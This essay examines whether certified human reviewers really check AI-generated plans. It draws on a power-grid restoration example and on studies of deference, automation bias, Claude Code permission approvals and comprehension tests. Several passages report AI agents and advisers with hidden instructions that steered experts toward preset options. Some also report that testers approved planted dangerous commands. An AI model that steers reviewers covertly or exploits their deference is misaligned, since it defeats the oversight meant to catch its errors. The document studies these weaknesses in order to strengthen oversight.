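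Kahneman and Klein also point out that most professionals are skilled at only some of their tasks. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Both the professionals and the people watching them find it hard to tell where the skill ends.

Klein's experience offers some support for the premise that reviewers know when they have not understood. He found that engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence, and know who could judge them better. Their professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Grid operators are more like these professionals than like stock pickers.

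The two researchers reconcile this with Kahneman's examples by arguing that experts are good at seeing when a situation doesn't fit a familiar pattern, but not at telling whether their own intuition about it is sound.

In the grid plan that raises the voltage from zero, the environment is regular enough to learn from, since inverters and relays obey the same physics every time. But the operator has never practised the method and so has had no chance to learn its cues. Even practice might not reveal the main hazard, which is that relays cannot detect faults while the voltage rises. This causes trouble only if a fault occurs in that interval, so an operator could use the method successfully many times and conclude that it was safe.

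The operator would probably notice that the plan was unusual, because every drill had started from a much higher voltage. They might then ask the AI system why and learn, correctly, that raising the voltage gradually prevents a surge of current in the transformers. The operator would feel more confident because the explanation made sense, but they would not have examined the relays and still wouldn't know what else to ask.

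Operators might not ask any questions about the recombined plan, since every step in it is familiar. They may therefore stop the new-principle plan more often, although the recombined plan is the one they know enough to assess.

### Rejection as a default

Defenders of certification can reply that reviewers don't need accurate self-knowledge if they are cautious enough. Many professions train people to stop when they are unsure. Nuclear plants teach their staff to do this, and airlines tell pilots to break off an approach that isn't stable by a certain height. Stopping is easier for a reviewer than for a pilot, because an unapproved plan is not carried out, while a pilot who breaks off an approach still has to fly the aircraft. Rejecting a good plan wastes time, but the reviewer can ask for another or call a specialist.

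This is a good reply where delay does little harm. A programmer who refuses to let a coding agent run a command usually loses a few minutes. But cautious reviewers have to stop many more plans than they would if they knew which ones they had misunderstood. With the correlation of 0.24 and one plan in five misunderstood, an operator who wanted to catch 80% of the misunderstood plans would have to stop nearly 70% of all plans.

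While an operator waits during a blackout, hospitals use up their generator fuel and the batteries that work the switches in substations run down. Suppose that rejecting a plan prolongs the blackout by two hours and carrying out a bad one prolongs it by twenty. Rejection is then worthwhile only if the plan has more than a one in ten chance of being bad. If 95% of the AI system's plans are sound and the operator's doubts are a poor guide to which ones are bad, stopping whenever in doubt will lengthen blackouts on average. But if a bad plan could destroy large transformers and leave the region short of power for months, even a slight doubt would justify waiting.

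Rejection can also become dangerous once a plan is under way. In the recombined plan, suppose an operator approves the early steps and has doubts only when the islands are due to join. They have an hour to resolve those doubts before the battery runs flat, and if they refuse to continue, the town loses power again. The operator could have rejected the plan safely only before the battery began supplying the town, when they had no reason to feel unsure.

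People don't always stop even when they know they should. The Flight Safety Foundation has reported that pilots break off only about 3% of unstable approaches, even though the limits for speed and descent are written down and their instruments show both. Most of those landings end well, so crews learn that continuing is fine. A reviewer's doubts are vaguer than an instrument reading and so easier to dismiss, even for a reviewer with no tendency to defer to the AI system.

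Kahneman and Klein observe that doubts and objections gradually disappear as an organisation commits itself to a major plan. They recommend Klein's *premortem*, in which team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. People produce more criticisms when told that the failure is certain. A control room could spare two minutes, and the exercise doesn't depend on anyone feeling unsure. It might lead an operator to ask what happens if the islands join late. It is less likely to bring up the relays unless somebody in the room already knows how they behave at low voltage.

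Caution helps least when a novel plan looks familiar, because the reviewer sees no reason to stop. Boeing's specialists, for example, did not think they were guessing when they classified an MCAS failure as a fault pilots already knew. A company could rely less on reviewers' sense of doubt by basing the decision to stop on something visible in the plan. For instance, it could send a specialist every plan that uses a method missing from the operator's syllabus. This rule would catch the slow rise from zero volts, but not the recombined plan, whose methods are all on the syllabus.

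## Whether qualified reviewers apply their judgement or defer to the AI

A certified reviewer can be capable of understanding a plan and still approve it without thinking. The use premise is that certified reviewers apply their competence to the plans they approve. The alternative is *deference*, which means adopting the AI system's view without judging it independently.

In the invented figures for the grid operator, the operator examined every plan and approved one in a hundred without understanding it. Suppose the same operator examines only nine plans in ten and approves the tenth unexamined. The share approved without understanding rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about eleven in a hundred. Further training or examining cannot bring it below ten in a hundred while the operator still approves one plan in ten unexamined.

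### An agent whose preferences came from a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Three Anthropic researchers, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested that assumption in a randomised trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (working out from data what effect something had) to analyse a dataset with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and make a recommendation.

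The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. Its board wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise to end it. The board left four choices to the analysts. They had to decide whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to compare how farms changed over time or compare their levels with statistical adjustments. They also had to decide whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on all members, and whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to big producers.

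Both options were defensible in each case. For each participant and decision, a coin flip that the participants did not know about determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

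People agreed with the coin 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. If participants either followed the agent or chose independently of it, the agent determined about 72% of the decisions, since the other 28% would match the coin half the time by chance (0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86).

| What the agent's preference might change | Estimated effect, in percentage points | p-value |
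|---|---|---|
| The choice made on the four analytical decisions | 72 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | 17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side one had already taken | 53 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large, so the two middle rows are inconclusive. The last row covers participants who had already taken a position, and they switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. Most participants had no position to switch from, because the agent stated its preference first in more than three-quarters of the decisions. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

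The participants were qualified by ordinary standards. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), reports that all of them had passed a test of causal inference, 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. Like a certificate, the entry test showed that they could reason about such choices, but they then mostly adopted whichever option the agent favoured. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how far they did so.

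With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience. Nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, and they knew the methods but not farming. A grid operator reviewing a restoration plan knows the equipment as well as the methods, and might defer to the AI less often.

### Whether following the agent was a mistake

Neither option in the trial was wrong, so nobody made an error by following the agent. An analyst with no opinion about how to weight farms loses little by taking the agent's suggestion. Some participants may also have used their judgement by considering the agent's argument and finding it convincing. The trial cannot distinguish them from participants who simply deferred.

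That distinction matters less for oversight than it seems. If the coin had landed the other way, most of the same people would have accepted the opposite case. If a reviewer's conclusion depends on which side the AI system argues, the review doesn't check the AI system's choice, even if the reviewer thought hard.

Each choice could also move the estimate by several percentage points, when the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A grid operator could similarly influence a restoration plan through its assumptions about demand, battery reserves and which customers come first. An operator who has accepted the AI system's assumptions may have only one plan left to approve.

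Deference had benefits too. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. The comparison group was only 11 people who had chosen not to use AI, so they may have differed in other ways. Still, if an AI system's work is usually better than the reviewer's own, a reviewer who always agrees will do well on average. Review is a safeguard for the cases where the AI system is wrong, which the experiment could not test because both of its options were defensible.

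Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues studied such occasions in an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026 and described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The 233 participants faced everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend, with one good option and three inferior ones. When an AI adviser had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, the odds that people preferred it rose roughly five- to eightfold. More than three-quarters of them still called the adviser helpful. The participants were not professionals working in their own field, so the result shows that such advice can mislead people, but not how well a licence would protect them.

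### Explaining a choice afterwards

After the trial with the coin flips, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify those decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None guessed that the agent's preferences had been set in advance, and participants who followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else.

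A supervisor who questioned these analysts would therefore have heard a correct account of what they did and a competent reason for each step. The supervisor would have had to read what the agent had written to discover that a coin flip had decided the matter. A fluent justification is poor evidence that someone reached a conclusion independently, although repeating an argument doesn't prove that they failed to understand it, since people also repeat good arguments that have convinced them.

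The same thing happens without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, yet the listed price swayed their valuations as much as it swayed those of undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while the agents mostly denied it and cited the property's features and their professional judgement. A certified reviewer may likewise find it easier to give a respectable reason for agreeing with the AI.

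*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers defer to the AI would have to vary what the AI proposes and see whether the reviewers' decisions follow its proposals, as the trial did.

### Prompts and plans in Claude Code

Anthropic has also published figures on how often users approve what Claude Code proposes in everyday use. The tool can ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and it can present a plan for the user to accept or reject. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, they approved 97%. *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) contrasts this with plans, 39% of which users rejected.

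A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of all commands. Someone has to plant a harmful command to test whether users would notice it.

量子位's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式* reports that Anthropic used a research supplier to test whether people would refuse a dangerous command. The supplier recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a specially built environment. Partway through the session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had seen more than 50 prompts.

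The experimenters also gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a second AI model, a classifier, judges each action in place of the user. The classifier stopped 937 of them (89%) and let 116 through. The testers had stopped six of those 116, so adding the human check to the automatic one would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had less to lose than a programmer working on their own computer, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary users. But according to 量子位, 62% of users had at some point told Claude Code to bypass permissions or to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

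Prompts and plans both let a person stop what an AI system proposes, and in both cases approving is the quickest way to get on with the work. But prompts arrive by the dozen and interrupt work the user has already started, and each shows only a fragment whose purpose may not be obvious. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and describes what the user is about to get.

The 39% rejection rate therefore supports the use premise, because people evidently read plans closely enough to object to them. It doesn't show that they object to the right ones. A user may reject one plan because it changes the wrong file, or because they now want something else, and still miss a dangerous step in the next plan they accept. Anthropic's planted commands tested only prompts. An equivalent test for plans would insert a serious flaw into some of them and count how many reviewers find it.

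A long restoration plan could also turn into a series of prompts. If the operator approves an outline and then confirms every breaker operation, the fortieth confirmation will be more like a programmer's fortieth permission prompt than like the decision to approve the outline.

Anthropic had an interest in these results. It published them with *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced that the tool would stop asking most users for permission, letting the agent work longer without interruption. The company chose the dangerous commands and built the classifier that caught them so well. But it also gave up charging many customers for the classifier's extra computation, and the gap is so large that the choice of commands probably doesn't explain all of it. Its coin-flip trial was less convenient for a company that sells the agent.

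The move to auto mode has largely removed people from the review of individual commands. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in recent versions. People who use it still decide what they want done, so their judgement now matters mainly for plans.

### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Some medical studies have tested whether clinicians accept computer advice that is known to be wrong. Researchers call the tendency to accept such advice *automation bias*, and European law requires people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be able to stay alert to it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists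 reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap comes from the help correct suggestions gave, so the table overstates the harm done by wrong ones. Experience still helped. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners, although the groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were right. An examination in which the AI system made no mistakes would have missed that difference. When the system gave a wrong grade, even the most experienced group was also wrong more than half the time.

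*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this figure is a share of errors, the clinicians could still have made fewer mistakes overall with the AI than without it.

Using an aid can worsen skilled people's judgement more than other people's. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six best became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six readers are very few, and the aid predates today's AI systems. But the result is plausible, because an aid that fails to mark a cancer can only cause a miss if the reader would have found the cancer alone.

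### How reviewing AI plans may erode the skill it needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents reduces reviewers' competence. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared for the hardest situations, when the machine fails and they have to step in.

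They describe several ways this could happen to reviewers. People who delegate the work have fewer chances to look for evidence or consider other approaches. They also lose track of the details, and programmers can find it hard to fix even simple problems in code an agent wrote. Experienced developers start to take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Experts seem especially prone to rely on an agent slightly outside their field, for example when programming in an unfamiliar language. In the grid example, a conventionally trained operator reviewing the new-principle plan is in that position.

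Their position paper takes much of its evidence from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. A 2025 Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues measured the skill of experienced professionals more directly. It compared colonoscopies that doctors at four centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain some of the fall.

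If the effect is real, a certificate loses value faster for people who work with AI. Reactor operators must spend a minimum number of shifts at the controls to keep their licences active, because regulators assume that doing the job maintains the skill. A reviewer who spends the same hours approving an AI system's plans might meet such a requirement while getting worse at judging them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and set up routines that preserve their skills. Grid companies already have such a routine in their yearly restoration drills, provided that operators do at least some of the drills without the AI system.

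### When experts did not defer

Experts do sometimes check an AI's work rather than defer to it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who used an AI agent to complete a data-science assessment that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Those with more data-science expertise more often broke the problem into parts and scrutinised what the agent produced, and accepted that they would finish less. All the participants had to think aloud as they worked, which may have made them more careful than usual.

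Some professionals also trust AI less than other sources. DIW Berlin (2026), a German economic research institute, reports an experiment in which 372 Danish family doctors judged the risk that a patient had a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis changed their judgements less than an equivalent rapid test did. This shows some independence from the AI, but giving it less weight is also a mistake if the two sources are equally informative.

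The data scientists in the hiring assessment resisted deferring to the AI, while those in the coin-flip trial mostly did not. One reason is that someone who checks the parts of a wrong solution can find a calculation that fails, whereas an analyst who checks a defensible choice finds nothing wrong with it. Deference is therefore probably most common where a plan depends on priorities and assumptions, such as how much reserve to leave in a battery.

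Another difference is how much of the work people did themselves. The experts who broke the task into parts had their own idea of what each part should produce. In the coin-flip trial, the agent usually spoke before the participant had formed a view. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore suggest that agents ask for the expert's opinion first, or make the best case for every option. Forming an opinion protects people only partly, since those who had one still gave it up more than half the time when the agent disagreed.

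Incentives also affect how much people defer to AI. In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, asked 3,132 people difficult questions and gave some of them access to AI advice that was deliberately wrong. People with access to the advice almost never declined to answer, and were right about a third as often as people without it. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made them follow the advice less, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI.

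An employer can change all of these conditions, but a licensing examination taken years earlier has no effect on them. A grid company could have its operator sketch a restoration sequence before seeing the AI system's plan, so that the operator has something to compare it with. During a blackout, though, sketching would use up some of the minutes that the AI system was supposed to save.

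## What a test of understanding of one plan can show

A grid company can check whether its operator understands tonight's plan by asking a few questions about it before anyone closes a breaker, instead of inferring this from a certificate. Choosing the questions is the hard part, because an operator who has missed the main danger can pass a poorly chosen set.

### Building a test for the grid plan

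The designer first lists what the reviewer must understand about this plan: its goal and mechanism, its assumptions, its irreversible steps and the signs that it should be stopped. Most other details, such as the number of a breaker, can stay out of the test because the operator can look them up.

Designers of a test on an AI plan can borrow question types from tests on research papers and code. Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), in *greCAPTCHA*, test whether researchers understand a paper that carries their name. They ask for the reason behind a choice that the paper doesn't explain, the meaning of a background concept, and the conditions under which the method would fail. They also ask which of several versions of a statement appears in the paper. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked programmers what a piece of their code was for and what would happen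 if somebody changed it.

Here are five questions for the recombined grid plan, with good answers in italics. As before, a 100-megawatt-hour battery supplies a town that draws 40 megawatts, and the islands are due to join after an hour and a half.

1. Why does the plan connect the town to the battery's island instead of the hydroelectric station's? *The battery can take on much larger blocks of customers at once.*
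2. Suppose the town draws 50 megawatts instead of 40. How late can the islands join before the town loses power? *Half an hour late instead of an hour, because the battery now lasts only two hours.*
3. The islands fail to synchronise at the planned time. How long do you have, and what do you do? *About an hour. Disconnecting half of the town's load would double that while the crew looks for another way to join the islands.*
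4. When is your last chance to stop the plan without cutting anyone off, and what would make you stop? *Just before the battery picks up the town. Stop if the battery isn't fully charged or the hydroelectric station isn't running steadily.*
5. Here is another version of the plan. Would you approve it? *No. The steps are the same, but the islands join after two and three-quarter hours, when the battery is already flat.*

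The plan contains none of these answers. This matters because participants in the study by Payan and colleagues could search the paper during the test, and the multiple-choice questions about its contents barely distinguished authors from other readers. The test was more accurate without those questions. Searching the altered grid plan would not reveal the flaw, because no line gives the time when the battery runs flat. Some altered versions should also be sound, or the operator will learn that there is always a flaw to find.

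An overall pass mark can also hide a serious gap in understanding. An operator who answers four of the five questions correctly scores 80%, enough to pass the reactor operators' written exam, but may have missed that the battery can run flat. In the Canadian medical examinations, most of the inconsistency was between questions about the same patient, so four correct answers are weak evidence about the fifth. The designer should therefore decide in advance which questions the operator must get right, as the NRC does with critical tasks.

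Finally, failing must have a consequence, but rejecting the plan at once would be too harsh. Payan and colleagues estimate that even at its best setting their test would wrongly flag about one author in five. Suppose a test of plans had the same error rate, and an operator understood 95 plans in 100. The operator would fail on about 19 plans they understood and at most five they didn't. A better rule would have the operator reread the relevant steps and answer a new question on the same point. After a second failure, the plan could go to a colleague, or the operator could ask the AI system for a different plan.

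### Quizzes before clinical trials

Researchers who test drugs and vaccines on people need each volunteer's informed consent, and some researchers quiz volunteers on the particular study before letting them sign the consent form. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies and estimated that only about three-quarters of participants understood the nature of the trial.

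*Lessons learnt from the first controlled human malaria infection study* (Hodgson, Juma and colleagues, 2015) describes an unusually strict quiz. The researchers deliberately infected healthy adults in Nairobi with malaria to establish a method for testing vaccines and drugs in Kenya. Volunteers had to have finished secondary school. They received an information sheet at least a day in advance and discussed the study one-to-one with a doctor, and all 146 who came for screening were happy to consent. They then had to answer every question on a written questionnaire correctly within three attempts, and could ask for clarification after each attempt.

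Nobody passed the quiz on the first attempt, and 55% needed all three attempts. Some may have misread a question, but the quiz still revealed gaps in understanding among people who were ready to agree. Passing on the third attempt is weaker evidence of understanding, because a volunteer who has asked about each wrong answer may have learned more about the quiz than about the study. The researchers valued the quiz mainly because it showed them what to explain again, and they planned longer information meetings for future studies.

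Other trials set different rules. *Reported willingness to participate in a hypothetical HIV vaccine trial* describes a quiz in Kenya with a pass mark of eight out of ten and two attempts. If its questions were true-or-false, someone guessing would have about a 5% chance of passing with one attempt and about 11% with two. *Typhoidal Salmonella human challenge studies* reports that when volunteers gave a wrong answer, the Oxford researchers who infected them with typhoid went over the information again until they could repeat it correctly.

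A quiz can also improve understanding, though the evidence is limited. In *Interactive Informed Consent* (2013), Rowbotham, Astin and colleagues randomly assigned people either to read a consent form on paper or to use a tablet that showed a video, the same form and a seven-question quiz. After a wrong answer, the tablet returned to the relevant passage before the person tried again. The quiz took about four minutes on average.

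A day later, 55 patients answered twelve questions about the study. Those who had used the tablet got 75% right, compared with 58% for those who had read the paper form.

| Questions on the next day's test | Tablet with quiz | Paper form |
|---|---|---|
| The five that also appeared in the quiz | 85.4% | 63.4% |
| The seven that did not | 67.6% | 54.1% |

The gain on new questions suggests that patients learned more than the quiz answers. But the tablet group also watched a video and spent nearly ten minutes longer on the material, so the quiz may account for only part of the gain.

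*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed randomised trials of 54 ways to improve consent, only three of which used questions with feedback. In one of the three, older volunteers who repeated a quiz up to three times after wrong answers scored 89%, significantly higher than the control group's 69%. The other two improved scores by about ten percentage points, but had only 24 and 32 participants, too few to rule out chance. Longer conversations with staff significantly improved understanding in three of six trials. In many other studies of quizzes, only people who fail the first attempt take the quiz again, which makes the comparison between groups unreliable.

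A company that wants its reviewers to understand plans might therefore do as well with a good conversation as with a quiz. A conversation can also include a test, as in "teach-back", where doctors ask patients to explain a treatment in their own words and then correct any mistakes. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a review of surgical consent in which interactive methods appeared to work best, particularly those with feedback or teach-back.

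### Easy questions and hard ones

The format of the questions strongly affects how much people seem to understand. Lindegger, Quayle and colleagues (2012), in *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials*, tested 35 adults on four difficult ideas, such as the risk that a vaccine could make someone more susceptible to infection. Their average scores ranged from 73% to 84% on closed questions, where people choose among given answers, and from 40% to 60% on open questions about the same ideas.

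MacQueen, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures*, found a similar gap between two randomly assigned groups of 40 Tanzanian women. One group judged statements about an imaginary trial true or false and got 32.4 of 39 points on average. The other described the trial in their own words and got 23.8. Both groups rated the material as easier to understand than their scores suggested. Part of the gap may come from women who knew a point but didn't think to mention it, or who were reluctant to speak.

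That caveat applies less to plan reviewers. The test needs to identify operators who could recognise "the battery may run flat" as true but would never have raised it themselves. A true-or-false question would miss them because it reveals the danger.

Questions about facts are also much easier than questions that require inference. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly, but only about 35% of participants correctly answered the one question that required them to draw a conclusion. Bad wording could explain the low score on that one question. Still, a test that asked only about facts in the plan would probably be easy to write and easy to pass.

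### What expertise leaves for the test to find

Volunteers in clinical trials are mostly laypeople, so their mistakes don't show how often a certified reviewer would fail. In the tablet experiment, Rowbotham and colleagues also tested 14 research professionals who were closer to reviewers, since most sat on the panels that approve such studies. Those who read the paper form scored 57% the next day, almost the same as the patients, and none of them could say what a volunteer would have to do during the study's main procedure. Fourteen people split between two versions are too few for a firm conclusion, but their general experience with consent forms did not visibly help them remember this one.

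The study by Payan and colleagues addresses the same question with more people. Its 31 participants, mostly doctoral students, each answered eight questions about one of their own papers and eight about an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before. An AI model wrote the questions and marked the answers. Participants averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen score on a participant's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time.

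About half of the participants were given an unfamiliar paper from their own field. They scored somewhat higher than the others, mostly on the questions about background concepts, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. This fits the earlier finding that general competence only weakly predicts performance on one case. Payan and colleagues argue that the sample was large enough, because the same methods detected the gap between participants' scores on their own papers and on unfamiliar ones. But that gap was much larger, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit of expertise. One participant who knew the field scored 50.6 on the unfamiliar paper after preparing for five minutes, nearly as high as on their own paper.

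A reviewer of an AI system's plan, like the readers of the unfamiliar paper, has little time to understand something somebody else wrote. Most reviewers would therefore fail if the pass mark were set at an author's level of understanding. Answering the grid questions requires less knowledge than an author has.

In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) had an AI examiner question 247 students about code they had submitted in an operating systems course. Students could use AI to write the code. In a typed dialogue of up to 16 minutes, the examiner asked three questions about particular lines and made them harder or easier depending on the answers. The scores had no detectable correlation with the quality of the code (−0.07), so good code did not show that the student could explain it. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) reports the same problem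 at New York University, where many students who handed in thoughtful project analyses could not explain a single decision in them.

Sarne's students did tend to score higher if they had higher grades across the whole degree, with a correlation of 0.42. This is close to the 0.40 in the worked example of an examination that predicts one new case. If we square it as in that example, general ability accounts for about 18% of the variation in students' scores. The rest includes real differences in how well students understood their own code, but also the examiner's errors. Sarne and colleagues have not yet compared its marks with those of human examiners.

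Balepur and colleagues provide evidence for both certification and testing. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited the code or with a chatbot that offered only short generic examples. In both groups, students who knew more about web programming beforehand understood their code better, as a defender of certification would predict. But students who used the agent understood their code considerably less well than those who used the chatbot, although both groups started with similar knowledge. A certificate based on that knowledge would not have revealed the difference. There was no such gap on questions about what would happen if the code changed, perhaps because each student answered only a few.

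### The STOC 2027 videos

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires an explanation of each paper. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the reason is that AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, and the organisers worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. The 99-member programme committee voted to adopt the rule, along with a limit of five submissions per author and an end to anonymous submission.

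STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a video of about 20 to 30 minutes for every paper. It should explain the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs, and the main difficulties and how the authors overcame them. At least one listed author must present the work on camera. Authors may use AI to prepare slides or edit the video, but not to give the talk. The video may not add new claims, correct errors or supply a missing proof. Videos were due on 16 November 2026, two weeks after the papers, and the committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

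Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. They still mainly judge the paper itself, and the committee suggests watching the video when they suspect that AI wrote a paper its authors don't understand. STOC's public list of submissions contains 1,665 papers, so watching every video once would take between 555 and about 830 hours, or roughly six to eight hours per committee member.

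The rule tests authors, while a plan-specific test examines the person who approves the plan. But an author who submits an AI-written proof, like a reviewer, vouches for work they did not do. One difference is that a recorded talk lets authors choose what to explain. They could rehearse a script, and nobody would interrupt to ask, for example, what happens without the second assumption. A single presenter can also speak for co-authors who do not understand the proof. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits in which auditors ask questions live, which avoids the problem of rehearsed scripts.

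Nobody knows yet how well the rule works. The organisers call it an experiment, and according to STOC's *Call for Papers*, authors won't hear the committee's decisions until 1 February 2027. Rejections alone won't show whether reviewers can recognise a lack of understanding in a video. Better evidence may come at the conference in June, when accepted authors have to answer questions.

### Who writes the questions and marks the answers

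Someone has to understand a plan well enough to write good questions about it, so critics of plan-specific tests can ask why that person doesn't simply approve the plan. The test seems unnecessary if someone on shift understands the plan that well, and impossible if nobody does.

Writing one question takes less knowledge than judging a whole plan, which weakens this objection. A specialist in protection relays may know nothing about which customers should come first, but can still write the question "What disconnects a faulty line while the voltage is rising?" The company can then put that question to every operator who receives a plan with a slow rise from zero volts, even when the specialist is unavailable. If the answer is a number, software can check it. A model of the grid could be used to calculate how long the battery lasts at 50 megawatts, even if no examiner had thought about that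 case.

Like a licensing examination, however, a stock of prepared questions covers only dangers that somebody has already noticed. More general questions can help find others. "Which safety equipment doesn't work normally during this step?" could lead an operator to consider the relays even if the person who wrote the question had never heard of grid-forming inverters. But somebody still has to know whether the operator's answer is right.

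The quickest solution is to have the AI system that wrote the plan write the test. The system has the details of the plan, but if it failed to account for the relays when planning, it will probably leave them out of the questions too. The test might instead cover why the voltage rises slowly, and an operator could pass by repeating the system's explanation without having considered faults. Similarly, in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), software developers who review AI-written code said that the tests and explanations supplied with it also need checking.

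A company can divide the work between people and AI. In the course that Sarne and colleagues describe, staff choose the kinds of question, such as design choices and error handling. The AI system then proposes topics for each assignment, and staff remove those that are unfair or that students could answer from the instructions alone. A separate AI model grades the transcript. Balepur's team wrote templates and had an AI model fill them in for each student's code. The team checked whether the wording of some multiple-choice questions gave away the answers by having two students answer them without seeing the code. They got 38% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A control room could easily do the same by giving its questions to an operator who hadn't read the plan.

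Using a different AI model to write the questions may help, but two models can miss the same problem. A human writer who has seen a restoration go wrong might think of something neither model considered.

Participants also had trouble with the marking. In the study by Payan and colleagues, 16 of the 31 participants disagreed with some of the AI grader's decisions, and 23 were unsure how much detail it expected. One complained that the grader had rejected their account of something they had invented. Another suspected serious flaws in the unfamiliar paper, but scored 8.4 and began to doubt their own judgement. That reaction would be especially worrying in a control room. If an operator correctly thinks a plan is dangerous and an AI grader marks the answer wrong, the operator could drop the very objection the test was meant to encourage. An operator who disputes a mark should therefore be able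 to delay the plan until another person has reviewed the disagreement.

### Borrowed answers, harmful plans and lack of time

A reviewer can also pass by repeating what the AI system said, as the analysts in the coin-flip trial did when they explained their choices. The best defence is to ask about something the AI system hasn't explained. An operator can repeat the reason for joining the islands after an hour and a half, but has to work out what happens if demand is 50 megawatts. In the study of research papers, one participant had asked an AI system to walk them through the unfamiliar paper and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper, though this is only one person. If operators can ask the AI system for answers during the test, it will measure the AI system's ability instead of their understanding.

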